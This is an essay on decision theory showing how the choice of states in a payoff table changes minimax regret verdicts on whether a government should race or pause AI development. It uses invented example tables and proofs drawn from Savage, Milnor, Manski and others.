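# How the choice of states changes minimax regret verdicts on racing or pausing AI

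## Minimax regret and the table of states it needs

Minimax regret is a rule for making decisions without probabilities. For each possible situation, the decision-maker works out how far each act falls short of the best act for that situation. They then pick the act whose largest shortfall across all situations is smallest. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, credits the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). But Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, wrote that Abraham Wald, whose theory of statistical decisions the rule modifies, had "more than foreshadowed" the idea.

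People now use the rule in arguments about advanced AI. Some want their own country or company to race, developing the technology as fast as possible in order to be first. Others want to pause, halting or sharply slowing the development of more capable systems. Both sides can list possible outcomes, including what might go wrong, but they cannot assign probabilities to them because they have no series of past cases to estimate from. Economists call this condition Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* mentions artificial intelligence as a possible example.

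### One table, worked through

Decision theorists set out such a choice as a table. Each row is an act, an option the decision maker has. Each column is a state, a way the world might be that the decision maker does not choose. Each cell holds the value of the outcome of that act in that state. Suppose a government must choose between racing and pausing, and worries about whether its rivals will build advanced AI. The values below are invented. Zero stands for a catastrophe such as human extinction, and 100 for the best result anyone hopes for.

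| | Rivals build | Rivals abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 50 | 50 |
| Pause | 10 | 100 |

Racing scores 50 whatever the rivals do, because in this example its danger comes from the technology. Pausing scores 100 if the rivals abstain and everybody gains time, and 10 if they go ahead and the government has to accept their terms. The table assumes that the rivals will make the same choice whichever act the government picks.

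The calculation starts with the best value in each column. If rivals build, the best value is 50, from racing, so racing has a regret of 0 and pausing has a regret of 40. If rivals abstain, the best value is 100, from pausing, so pausing has a regret of 0 and racing has a regret of 50.

| | Regret if rivals build | Regret if rivals abstain | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 50 | 50 |
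| Pause | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Pausing has the smaller of the two largest regrets, so minimax regret favours pausing. If v(a, s) is the value of act a in state s, the regret of a in s is the maximum of v(b, s) over all available acts b, minus v(a, s). The rule picks the act whose largest regret across all states is smallest. Regret in this sense doesn't require anyone to feel anything, and Savage wrote "loss" instead because he thought "regret" too charged with emotion.

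Maximin, the rule that picks the act whose worst outcome is best, gives the opposite answer. It favours racing, whose worst outcome is 50, over pausing, whose worst outcome is 10. The answers differ because maximin compares the acts' worst outcomes even when they occur in different states, while regret compares the acts' outcomes in the same state.

Expected utility is the standard rule for anyone who has probabilities. It multiplies each value in a row by the probability of its column and adds up the results. Racing has an expected utility of 50 whatever the probabilities are. Pausing has an expected utility of 100 − 90p, where p is the probability that rivals build, so racing has the higher expected utility once p passes 5/9, or about 56 per cent. Minimax regret does not use p, which appeals to people who think any figure for it would be invented.

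Minimax regret can pick an act that risks the lowest payoff in the table, so it is not a cautious rule. In Bonanno's worked example, which has three states, the first act pays $10, $10 and $2, the second pays $1, $30 and $1, and the third pays $4, $18 and $7. Maximin picks the third act because it never pays less than $4. If each dollar is worth the same, minimax regret picks the second act, even though it pays only $1 in two of the three states. The second act's largest regret is 9, compared with 20 for the first act and 12 for the third, which both fall short of the $30 available in the middle state.

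Savage also let the decision maker choose at random. In the table above, racing with probability 4/9 and pausing with probability 5/9 would cut the largest expected regret to about 22. Statisticians routinely randomise, but a government is unlikely to choose its AI policy that way. Without randomising, the largest regret is 50 for racing and 40 for pausing.

### Why a ranking is not enough

Regrets are differences between values, so minimax regret requires an interval scale, on which those differences are meaningful. Celsius temperature is an example, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. A ranking alone is not enough. Suppose the government can say only that a joint pause is best, racing comes next, and pausing alone is worst. The numbers 100, 50 and 10 fit this ranking, but so do 100, 70 and 10. Changing 50 to 70 in both cells of the racing row lowers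 the largest regret of racing from 50 to 30 and raises that of pausing from 40 to 60, so the rule now favours racing instead of pausing. Maximin, which uses only the order, picks racing either way. Multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding a constant does not change the minimax regret verdict. For example, doubling the original values and adding seven makes the largest regrets 100 for racing and 80 for pausing, so the rule still favours pausing.

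Bonanno obtains meaningful differences between utilities from a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, which measures how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another by the gambles they would accept. If catastrophe is set at 0 and the best outcome at 100, the result of racing is worth 50 to someone who is indifferent between it and an even chance of the other two. A cabinet or company board would find such judgments hard to make. People who turn to minimax regret because they cannot estimate the odds of extinction must still decide what odds of extinction they would accept in exchange for a given benefit.

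The same requirement arises in other fields. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, considers the choice between moderate and aggressive cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Moderate cuts cost less but allow more warming, so choosing between the two requires estimates of how large the costs and the damage would be.

### States are descriptions

The states, which form the table's columns, need as much care as the values. Savage defined a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer for inspection, or throw it away. The two states are that the sixth egg is good and that it is rotten. They form a partition, which is a set of states that do not overlap and together cover all the possibilities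 considered.

If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette, Savage's remedy is to split the states. Whether the egg is good or rotten, combined with whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette, gives four states instead of two. Splitting states this way is called refining, and merging them is called coarsening. A dozen eggs, any of which may be rotten, have 4,096 possible states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in the dozen can merge these into two, each covering 2,048 of the original states.

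"Rivals build" and "rivals abstain" are also merged descriptions. Each covers worlds where alignment, the task of making an AI system do what its developers intend, is easy and worlds where it is hard. Here is the government's choice again, with those worlds listed separately.

| | Rivals build, alignment easy | Rivals build, alignment hard | Rivals abstain, alignment easy | Rivals abstain, alignment hard |
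|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Pause | 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Racing succeeds if alignment is easy and ends in catastrophe if it is hard. Pausing goes well if the rivals abstain. If they build, the government has to accept their terms at best, and at worst their AI escapes control and causes the catastrophe anyway. The earlier table merges some of these states. Its 50 for racing is the midpoint of 100 and 0, and its 10 for pausing when rivals build is the midpoint of 20 and 0.

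An analyst could use two columns, three by splitting only "rivals build", or all four. The last two columns below give expected utility, assuming the four detailed states are equally likely.

| States listed | Largest regret: race | Largest regret: pause | Minimax regret | Maximin | Expected utility: race | Expected utility: pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50 | 40 | Pause | Race | 50 | 55 |
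| Three | 50 | 80 | Race | Tie | 50 | 55 |
| Four | 100 | 80 | Pause | Tie | 50 | 55 |

The minimax regret verdict changes from pausing to racing and back to pausing, although nothing about the rivals or the technology has changed. With three states, the table shows the full regret of pausing if rivals build AI that works, but averaging still hides the full regret of racing if rivals abstain and alignment is hard. The fourth column shows that regret, which is 100.

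Some of the trouble comes from the merged values, because the analyst has to choose a single value for each act in the merged state. Taking the midpoint amounts to treating easy and hard alignment as equally likely, and a government with good grounds for that would have less need of a rule for decisions under ignorance. Taking the worse value, or the value in whichever world the analyst finds more typical, would produce different two-column tables. Some splits are harmless, since splitting a column into exact copies of itself doesn't change any of the regrets.

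By Savage's definition, "rivals build" is not a state if the outcome also depends on alignment. But Savage also accepted that people have to work with small, simplified worlds, so an analyst cannot tell from the definition alone how much detail each state needs.

### Why the rule appeals to people comparing racing and pausing

Once "rivals build" has been split, both acts have a cell worth 0, so they tie under maximin. Ties like this are likely wherever both acts can end in catastrophe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, names loss of control, misuse, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in as the risks of the present course. A country that pauses alone could still face any of them.

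*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the worst case of pausing with the worst case of continuing and judges them equally severe. If development continues, developers may deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the fault. If responsible developers pause, reckless ones may deploy such a system anyway, and the work that accumulated during the pause may then be released all at once. The essay advises comparing the severity of bad scenarios rather than their number, because framing can turn one scenario into several. But severity also depends on framing. In the government's table, the worst outcome of racing changed from 50 to 0 when the "rivals build" column was split in two.

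Two acts with the same worst outcome can still have different regrets. If rivals build and alignment is hard, both acts score 0, which is the best available value, so neither has any regret. That column therefore doesn't affect the verdict, which depends on the columns where the choice changes the outcome. Researchers who train AI agents value regret for much the same reason. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) discusses training in which an adversary picks the environments an agent must practise on. An adversary that minimises the agent's score tends to pick impossible environments, where even the best policy does badly, while one that maximises regret avoids them.

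Savage objected that maximin can make evidence worthless. In his example, a ladder may be defective. Replacing it has a payoff of −1 in either state, while using it has a payoff of −10 if it is defective and 1 if it is sound. Maximin requires replacing the ladder however many tests suggest that it is sound, because no policy can do better than −1 if it is defective. Under minimax regret, a test can be worth using. Replacing the ladder outright has a largest regret of 2, the difference between −1 and 1 when the ladder is sound. Suppose a free test errs one time in ten. Using the ladder only if it passes has an average regret of 0.9 if it is defective and 0.2 if it is sound. The larger of these is below 2, so minimax regret favors testing over replacing the ladder outright.

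Even so, Savage regarded minimax regret as at best a rule of thumb, most acceptable when it keeps the largest possible loss small compared with what other serious options put at risk. The government's table fails that condition, because the largest possible losses are 40 against 50 in its coarse form and 80 against 100 in its fullest. Savage also discussed Herman Chernoff's objection that adding a new act can change the rule's choice among the old ones, as if a customer switched from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also had goose. Chernoff's objection concerns the table's rows, but the columns cause a similar difficulty, which has already come up in the debate over pausing.

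*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses minimax regret to argue that no self-preserving power can pause. In the essay, the largest regret from pausing arises if a rival secretly continues, reaches superintelligence first and leaves the pauser permanently subordinate, while the largest regret from defecting from a pause is a finite penalty for getting caught. A commenter replied that AI systems, rather than any country, might win, and that a pause could lower this risk by giving people time to learn. The writer conceded that the model gives winning a positive value and that winning becomes a lottery if the winner might face devastation, but did not change the conclusion.

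The state "we get there first" combined worlds where the winner controls the AI with worlds where nobody does. If the second group gets its own column and the commenter is right that waiting improves the odds, defecting may have the larger regret. The two could agree about every rival's intentions and still reach opposite verdicts. How far does a minimax regret verdict on racing or pausing depend on the analyst's choice of states, and is there a principled way to make that choice?

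## What can be proved about splitting and merging states

Simple arithmetic partly determines how far the verdict depends on the choice of states, whatever the truth about AI. An example with five states makes the proofs easier to follow. A government again chooses between racing and pausing. Alignment may be easy or hard, and a rival may build advanced AI or abstain. If alignment is hard and the rival abstains, there may or may not be a warning shot, a serious but survivable AI incident that shows the danger before a catastrophe. The numbers are invented and are not evidence about AI.

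| State | Race | Pause | Race minus pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment easy, rival builds | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Alignment easy, rival abstains | 80 | 90 | −10 |
| Alignment hard, rival builds | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| Alignment hard, rival abstains, warning | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| Alignment hard, rival abstains, no warning | 0 | 90 | −90 |

This table lists the states as rows, unlike the earlier ones, so that the last column can show the differences. When alignment is hard, racing scores 70 with a warning and 0 without one, because a government that is racing can still stop if a warning comes.

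Suppose an analyst merges states and fills the merged cells with averages. The analyst uses probabilities of 0.2 for hard alignment, 0.5 for a rival that builds and 0.5 for a warning, and treats these as independent of one another and of what the government does. If the rival builds, racing is worth 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 10 = 66 and pausing is worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22, so pausing has a regret of 44. If the rival abstains, the same method gives 71 for racing and 89 for pausing, so racing has a regret of 18. Here are the results for four ways of listing the states.

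| States listed | Largest regret: race | Largest regret: pause | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival builds, rival abstains | 18 | 44 | Race |
| Alignment easy, alignment hard | 35 | 25 | Pause |
| The four combinations of these | 50 | 60 | Race |
| All five | 90 | 60 | Pause |

The minimax regret verdict changes from each row to the next. Expected utility stays at 68.5 for racing and 55.5 for pausing in all four tables, because averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging once. The maximin verdict also changes, from racing when the table lists only the rival's choices to pausing in the other three cases.

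Five states can be grouped in 52 ways, from one group of all five to five separate states. With these values and probabilities, minimax regret favours racing in 29 of them and pausing in 23. Many of the 52 would be odd choices, but an analyst could defend any of the four in the table.

### Splits that change nothing

Suppose the analyst splits "alignment easy, rival builds" according to whether it snows in Oslo on New Year's Day. Racing scores 80 and pausing 20 either way. Both new states have the same regrets as the original, so the split only repeats one number in each act's list of regrets, which cannot change the largest regret. The same proof works for any number of acts and copies.

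The Laplace rule, which gives every listed state the same probability and then maximises expected utility, fails this test. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example in which one act scores 8 and 2 in two states and another scores 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, the first act has an expected utility of 5 and the second has 4. Splitting the second state into two exact copies gives each of the three states a probability of one third, so the first act now has 4 and the second has 5. The largest regret is 5 for the first act and 7 for the second, both before and after the split, so minimax regret picks the first act both times.

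*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) makes the same point with an investor choosing shares under three economic scenarios. Splitting one scenario by whether there is life on Mars changes which share the Laplace rule selects. If the investor then learned that Mars is lifeless, the Laplace choice would change back. Minimax regret selects the same share throughout, because that share's largest regret is 26 and the runner-up's is 27.

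Sinn (1980) defends equal probabilities in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, but draws the states as a tree and divides the probability equally among the branches at each fork. Life on Mars would be a fork inside one economic scenario. The scenario would keep its probability of one third, each of its two versions would get a sixth, and the investor's original choice would return. This prevents copies of a state from changing the choice, but the analyst has to choose the shape of the tree. In the five-state example, a flat list gives each state a fifth, and racing trails pausing by 14 points. A tree that forks on alignment, then on the rival, then on the warning gives a quarter to each of the top three states in the table and an eighth to each of the other two, and racing trails by 5 points.

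Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied such rules axiomatically for the RAND Corporation. The version he published in 1954 includes an axiom called column duplication, which requires that adding a copy of a state already in the table not change how the acts rank. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, thought this property captures complete ignorance better than any other, because dividing a state into substates then has no effect on the decision. His description is broader than the formal condition, which covers only substates in which every act has the same outcome as before. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) has a similar axiom for a person who comes to see one state as two "by way of considering some new parameter", and it too applies only if the new parameter leaves the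 outcomes unchanged. Whether a warning comes is also a new parameter, but it changes the value of racing from 35 to either 70 or 0, so neither axiom covers it.

TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010), which borrow Milnor's title, call the column duplication axiom unimportant for their field and favour the Laplace rule. Gustafsson proves that no rule can satisfy the axiom together with four other attractive conditions.

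Splitting a state into near-copies changes the regrets only slightly. If no act's value in the new states differs by more than *e* from its value in the old state, no regret can differ from the old one by more than 2*e*, because a regret is one value minus another. With the four combinations as states, the largest regrets are 50 for racing and 60 for pausing, so a split that moves no value by more than 2 points changes each regret by at most 4 and cannot reverse the verdict. To change the regrets substantially, a split has to separate worlds in which the acts turn out quite differently, such as those with easy and hard alignment, or with and without a warning.

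### With two acts, only the extreme differences count

Let D be the value of racing minus the value of pausing in a given state. Where D is positive, racing is the better act and pausing has a regret of D. Where D is negative, pausing is better and racing has a regret of −D. So if each act is better somewhere, the largest regret of pausing is the largest D, and the largest regret of racing is the smallest D with its sign reversed. Racing wins when the largest regret of pausing exceeds that of racing, which is to say when

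largest D + smallest D > 0.

If one act is better in every state, it has no regret, so minimax regret selects it. The sum has the right sign here too.

With the four combinations as states, the differences are 60, −10, −20 and −50. The largest plus the smallest is 10, so racing wins. Splitting the −50 state into worlds with and without a warning replaces −50 with −10 and −90. The sum becomes 60 − 90 = −30, and pausing wins. The differences in between have no influence. If the analyst added a hundred states to the original four, each with pausing better by 49 points, racing would still win.

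When merged cells hold averages, the difference in a merged state is an average of the differences in the states it covers. An average always lies within the range of its inputs, so a split can raise the largest D or lower the smallest D, but it cannot lower the largest or raise the smallest. By the same test, a split can reverse a verdict for racing only if it reveals a state in which pausing's advantage is greater than racing's advantage in any state. The split that revealed a difference of −90 meets this condition, because racing's largest advantage is 60. A difference of −55 would have made the result closer without changing the verdict.

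The exposed state can determine the verdict even if it is very unlikely. By the analyst's figures, hard alignment with an abstaining rival and no warning has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. This state determines the five-state verdict, and would still do so if its probability were one in a million.

Both sides in a debate can use this. A supporter of pausing can search the merged states for a world in which racing does far worse and give it its own row. A supporter of racing can do the same for a world in which pausing does far worse. If outcomes are scored from 0 to 100, both acts have a maximum regret of 100 once the table has one state in which racing brings the best outcome (100) and pausing brings catastrophe (0), and another in which these are reversed. The rule then gives a tie, and no further split can break it, because no regret can exceed 100.

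The test works only for two acts, because a third act may have the best outcome in some states. That raises the regret of the other two in those states and, as Chernoff objected, can change the choice between them. Denœux adds a share that pays 100 in one scenario and nothing in the other two. The new share's largest regret is 49, so it is not chosen. But adding it raises the previous winner's largest regret from 26 to 30 and leaves the runner-up's at 27, so the runner-up wins. Adding the option of slowing down by half could change the choice between racing and pausing in the same way.

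A government could also choose the speed of AI development from a continuous range. Anderson and Zachary (2022) prove in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that if a decision consists of *n* continuous quantities, at most *n* + 1 states determine the minimax regret choice, however many the analyst lists. The proof assumes that the choice is unique, that any mixture of two permitted decisions is also permitted, and that a mixture never produces more regret than the worse of the two decisions.

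When the government chooses a single quantity, such as the speed of AI development, at most two states determine its choice. At the chosen speed, it cannot lower its largest regret by going faster or slower. Some state must therefore give at least that much regret at faster speeds, and some state must do so at slower speeds. The government could delete all the other states without changing its speed. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up choosing a handful of scenarios just as arbitrarily.

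### Merging never raises a largest regret

An analyst could fill a merged cell with the act's average value across the merged states, its worst value, or its best. With any of these methods, and any number of acts, merging can lower an act's largest regret but cannot raise it.

To see why, take any act *a*, and let *b* be the act with the highest value in the merged state. The regret of *a* in that state is the merged value of *b* minus the merged value of *a*.

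- **Averages.** The regret of *a* in the merged state is the average of v(*b*, *s*) − v(*a*, *s*) over the states *s* that went into it. In each of those states, this difference is no bigger than the regret of *a*. The average is therefore no bigger than the largest of those regrets.
- **Worst values.** Let *s* be the state in which *a* does worst. The merged value of *b* is its own worst value, which is no higher than v(*b*, *s*). The regret of *a* in the merged state is therefore at most v(*b*, *s*) − v(*a*, *s*), which is no bigger than its regret in *s*.
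- **Best values.** Let *s* be the state in which *b* does best. The merged value of *a* is its own best value, which is at least v(*a*, *s*). Again the regret of *a* in the merged state is at most v(*b*, *s*) − v(*a*, *s*), and so no bigger than its regret in *s*.

A coarse table can therefore understate an act's largest regret but never overstate it. It can understate regret more for one act than for another, which can change the verdict. Merging the states with and without a warning cuts the largest regret of racing from 90 to 50. The largest regret of pausing stays at 60, because it arises when alignment is easy and the rival builds, and the merger does not affect that state.

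The method used to fill the merged cell can also change the verdict, even when the four states and the five outcomes behind them stay the same. If the analyst uses worst values, racing gets 0 and pausing 80, so racing's largest regret is 80 and pausing wins. With best values, racing gets 70 and pausing 90, so racing's largest regret is 20 and racing wins comfortably.

These results assume that the analyst treats every act alike. Suppose racing and pausing both score 0 in one world and 100 in another, so neither has any regret. If the analyst merges the two worlds and enters the worst value for racing and the best for pausing, racing now has a regret of 100. An argument that compares the worst case of one policy with the hoped-for case of another has the same flaw, though it is less obvious. The proof for averages would also fail if racing itself made hard alignment more likely, because racing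 and pausing would then need different weights. The same problem raises the question of whether a rival's choices can count as states.

Verdicts based on dominance are safer when states are merged. Manski reports a consensus among decision theorists that nobody should choose an act if another is at least as good in every state and better in some. If pausing is better than racing in every detailed state, it is also better in every merged state, as long as the analyst uses the same one of the three methods for both acts. In the example, pausing is better in all three states with hard alignment, so someone certain that alignment is hard could merge those three in any way and would still pause. Splitting states, however, can break dominance. Racing dominates by 68.5 to 55.5 in the table with a single merged state, but it does not dominate in any of the four tables above.

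Analysts can average the regrets instead of the values. Anderson and Zachary consider planners who fix the probabilities within groups of scenarios and apply the minimax rule only between the groups. Grouping the five states by alignment and averaging the regrets gives largest regrets of 35 for racing and 30 for pausing. Averaging the values gave 35 and 25, so pausing wins either way. The figure for pausing is higher with averaged regrets because they compare pausing with the best policy for each choice the rival might make, while averaged values compare it with the best single policy for a world of easy alignment.

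### Naming an uncertainty removes its probability

If a table has two acts and two states, the largest D and the smallest D are the two differences, and racing wins when their sum is positive. Half the sum has the same sign, and it equals racing's lead in expected utility when each state has a probability of one half. Minimax regret therefore always agrees with expected utility at even odds in such a table. A government that adopted minimax regret because it distrusted probabilities would still be choosing as if alignment had a one-half probability of being hard.

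In the alignment table, the differences are 25 if alignment is easy and −35 if it is hard. Half their sum is −5, so pausing would lead by 5 in expected utility if the analyst gave hard alignment a probability of 0.5. Her original probability was 0.2, which puts racing ahead by 13. Making easy and hard alignment into states therefore has the same effect on the verdict as replacing her 0.2 with 0.5.

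When a table averages over an uncertainty instead of splitting it into states, the probability still matters. Raising the probability of hard alignment from 0.2 to 0.5 has no effect on the alignment table or on the tables with four and five states. The largest regrets for racing and pausing remain 50 and 60 with four states, and 90 and 60 with five. But the table that lists only the rival's choices averages over alignment, and its largest regrets change from 18 and 44 to 30 and 20. The verdict switches from racing to pausing when the probability passes 5/12, or about 42 per cent. Expected utility switches at the same point because the analyst happens to think the rival equally likely to build or abstain, which matches the even odds that minimax regret imposes in this table.

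The reverse is true of the probability that the rival builds. Changing it leaves the table of rival states unchanged, but it changes the values in the alignment table, where the verdict switches from pausing to racing once the probability passes 0.6. Two analysts could therefore agree on every value and every probability and still disagree about what to do, because they used different tables. The one using the alignment table could truthfully say that her verdict does not depend on how hard alignment is likely to be, but it would depend heavily on how likely the rival is to build. The one using the rival table could truthfully say that his verdict does not depend on the rival's probability of building, but it would depend heavily on how hard alignment is likely to be.

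With two acts and more than two states, the rule behaves as if the two states with the extreme differences had a probability of one half each and the rest had none. In the five-state table, those two states are "easy, rival builds" and "hard, rival abstains, no warning", to which the analyst assigns probabilities of 40 per cent and 5 per cent.

With three acts there may be no probabilities that fit. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three scenarios, in which the costs of each decision are also its regrets:

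| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision x | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision y | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision z | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax regret selects x, whose largest regret is 4, compared with 5 for each of the others. But the cost of x is at least 3 in every scenario, while the average cost of y and z is at most 2.5. Whatever the probabilities, at least one of y and z has an expected cost of 2.5 or less, so nobody minimising expected cost would choose x. Since x is the compromise option, anyone who favours a middle course between racing and pausing because of minimax regret should check whether any probabilities would support it.

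The gap need not be large in practice. Anderson and Zachary also simulated choices among three decisions in two equally likely scenarios, with costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. Minimax regret led to an average cost of 0.3286, compared with 0.3429 for minimax cost, which is maximin applied to costs. Always choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost would give 0.325. However, the two scenarios were equally likely, and minimax regret would have done worse if one of them had been a remote possibility.

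### One state, or every combination of outcomes

If an analyst merges all the states into one, the act with the highest value has no regret, so minimax regret picks it. The verdict then depends entirely on how the states are merged. If the cells hold averages, the rule is equivalent to expected utility, and racing wins by 68.5 to 55.5. If they hold worst values, it is equivalent to maximin, and pausing wins by 20 to 0. Manski remarks that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two agree only in special cases. A table with one column of worst values is such a case.

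Now carry splitting to its limit. Suppose that any outcome of racing can occur together with any outcome of pausing, and that the table has a state for each combination. One state then pairs the best outcome of racing with the worst of pausing, and this gives the largest D. Another pairs the worst outcome of racing with the best of pausing, which gives the smallest D. Adding the two gives

(best of racing + worst of racing) − (best of pausing + worst of pausing).

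Racing wins when this is positive, which means that it has the higher midpoint between its best and worst outcomes.

In the example, racing ranges from 0 to 80 and pausing from 20 to 90. The midpoints are 40 and 55, so pausing wins. The five-state table already reaches this limit because it contains both extreme pairings, 80 with 20 and 0 with 90. Adding states for the other combinations of these outcomes would leave the largest regrets at 90 for racing and 60 for pausing.

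Choosing by midpoints is a special case of a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, which scores each act by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow later proved that a family of rules can depend only on each act's best and worst outcomes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short version of the proof. It assumes that labels don't matter, that merging two states makes no difference if each act being compared has the same outcome in both, that an act is at least as good as another if it does at least as well in every state, and that preferences are transitive.

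Suppose one act scores 20, 20 and 90 across three states, and another scores 90, 90 and 20. Neither act distinguishes the first state from the second, so those two states can be merged. The acts then score 20, 90 and 90, 20, which differ only in how the states are labelled, so they must tie. Relabelling the original three states also turns 90, 90, 20 into 20, 90, 90, so those tie as well. By transitivity, 20, 20, 90 ties with 20, 90, 90. An act that scores 20, 50 and 90 lies between these two and must tie with both, so the middle value makes no difference. A reader of the post concluded that people who refuse to assign probabilities have no principled way to weigh the middling cases.

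Minimax regret is not in this family. Applied to each pair by itself, it gives the ties that rest on labels. But it ranks 20, 90, 90 above 20, 20, 90 when those are the only two acts, because 20, 90, 90 then has no regret in any state. This is possible because its comparisons depend on which acts are available, so two acts that each tie with a third need not tie with each other. When the outcomes of two acts can occur in every combination, its ranking still depends only on their best and worst outcomes, as the Hurwicz rule's does.

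The midpoint result implies that adding more detail to the states may not settle whether to race or pause. If racing and pausing could each lead to anything from extinction to the best possible future, in every combination, both midpoints would be 50 and the rule would favor neither option. To get a verdict, someone has to rule out some combinations. A supporter of racing might argue that if racing ends in catastrophe, a rival would have caused the same catastrophe during a pause, so a state with 0 for racing and 90 for pausing does not exist. A supporter of pausing might argue that a rival who builds AI safely would leave the pauser with much more than 20. Both arguments depend on claims about AI and rivals that the rule cannot provide.

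### Milnor's axioms and the range of outcomes

None of these results makes minimax regret arbitrary once the table is fixed. Milnor showed that it is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of axioms, which Puppe and Schlag (2006) restate in plain terms in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. Preferences must rank all the acts consistently. The labels of acts and states must not matter. An act that does better in every state must rank higher. Small changes in the values must not cause jumps in the ranking. Adding a copy of a state must not change the ranking, and choosing between two equally good acts by coin toss must be at least as good as either of them.

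Maximin also satisfies all of these conditions. The two rules differ in how they treat new acts and changes to a whole column. Maximin satisfies row adjunction, which requires that adding a new act never change the ranking of the existing acts. Minimax regret satisfies only a weaker condition, which requires this only when the new act is not strictly better than all the others in any state. Unlike maximin, minimax regret satisfies an axiom that Milnor called column linearity and TU Delft calls bonus invariance, which requires that the choice stay the same if every act gets the same bonus in one state. The bonus raises the best value in the column and every other value by the same amount, so the regrets don't change.

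Bonus invariance has some appeal in a race over AI. Suppose a cure for cancer will arrive if alignment is easy, whether or not the government pauses. That benefit can affect the choice between racing and pausing under maximin, but not under minimax regret. But the axioms apply to a table whose states have already been chosen. Only column duplication deals with dividing states more finely, and it covers only new columns that copy existing ones. Two analysts could therefore accept every axiom, apply minimax regret correctly to the five-state example and still disagree because one listed four states and the other five.

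Puppe and Schlag found a further gap in Milnor's proofs, which assume that the same outcomes are possible in every state. Often they are not. For example, a firm's worst result in a boom may be better than its best result in a recession. The axiom about labels is the only one that compares outcomes across states. It does so by swapping outcomes between states, so it doesn't apply when two states have no outcomes in common.

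Puppe and Schlag illustrate the problem with payoffs of 0 or 1 in a bad state and 10, 20 or 25 in a good one. One act scores 0 in the bad state and 20 in the good one, and another scores 1 and 10. Maximin picks the second act because it scores one point more in the bad state. But a rule that ignores the bad state and picks the first act satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for maximin too. Puppe and Schlag show that minimax regret has the same problem, even though regret compares acts only within a state. When good and bad states are completely separate, a rule that ignores the good ones, or one that ignores the bad ones, also satisfies the axioms for minimax regret.

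Suppose, then, that every outcome with hard alignment were worse than every outcome with easy alignment. Under the axioms, a government could apply minimax regret to the easy states alone or to the hard states alone. With the differences in the five-state example, the easy states would favour racing, with largest regrets of 10 for racing and 60 for pausing, and every hard state would favour pausing. The example does not fully separate the two groups, because some outcomes with hard alignment are as good as any with easy alignment. However, many people who worry about extinction do describe the two kinds of world as completely separated.

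Puppe and Schlag also prove that minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies the axioms when a standard independence condition replaces column linearity, provided that the states' ranges of outcomes overlap. This means that, for any two states, the best possible outcome in one must be strictly better than the worst possible outcome in the other. Splitting states makes this condition harder to meet, because a more detailed description usually leaves fewer possible outcomes in each state. In the five-state table, if alignment is hard and the rival builds, the better of the two outcomes is 30. If alignment is easy and the rival abstains, the worse of the two is 80. The proof therefore does not cover the table unless other outcomes are possible in those states.

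## Race models recalculated with alignment risk as a state

The examples so far have treated alignment as either easy or hard. Many forecasters instead estimate the probability that advanced AI will end in catastrophe. An analyst can use either possible values of that probability or the outcomes themselves as the states, and the minimax regret verdict may depend on which they use.

### Chances or outcomes as states

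Suppose racing is worth 100 if it is safe and 0 if it ends in catastrophe, while pausing is worth 60 either way. The analyst believes the chance of catastrophe from racing is between 0.1 and 0.5.

If each possible level of alignment risk is a state, racing is worth its average value in each state, which falls from 90 when the risk is 0.1 to 50 when it is 0.5. Racing's largest regret is 10, at a risk of 0.5, and pausing's is 30, at a risk of 0.1, so minimax regret favours racing.

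Now suppose the states are "racing would end in catastrophe" and "racing would be safe". Racing has a regret of 60 if it would end in catastrophe, and pausing has a regret of 40 if racing would be safe. The rule favours pausing, however small the chance of catastrophe. (The word "would" is needed. "Catastrophe happens" is not an act-independent state, because in this example the government can prevent the catastrophe by pausing.)

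Doctors face a choice with the same structure. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes a doctor who must choose between surveillance and aggressive treatment for patients who may develop a disease. For a woman at risk of breast cancer, surveillance may mean regular mammograms and examinations, and aggressive treatment may mean preventive drugs or a mastectomy. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, assumes that the treatment affects how severe the disease is and whether the patient suffers side effects, but not whether the disease occurs. The chance of illness is therefore act-independent and can serve as a state.

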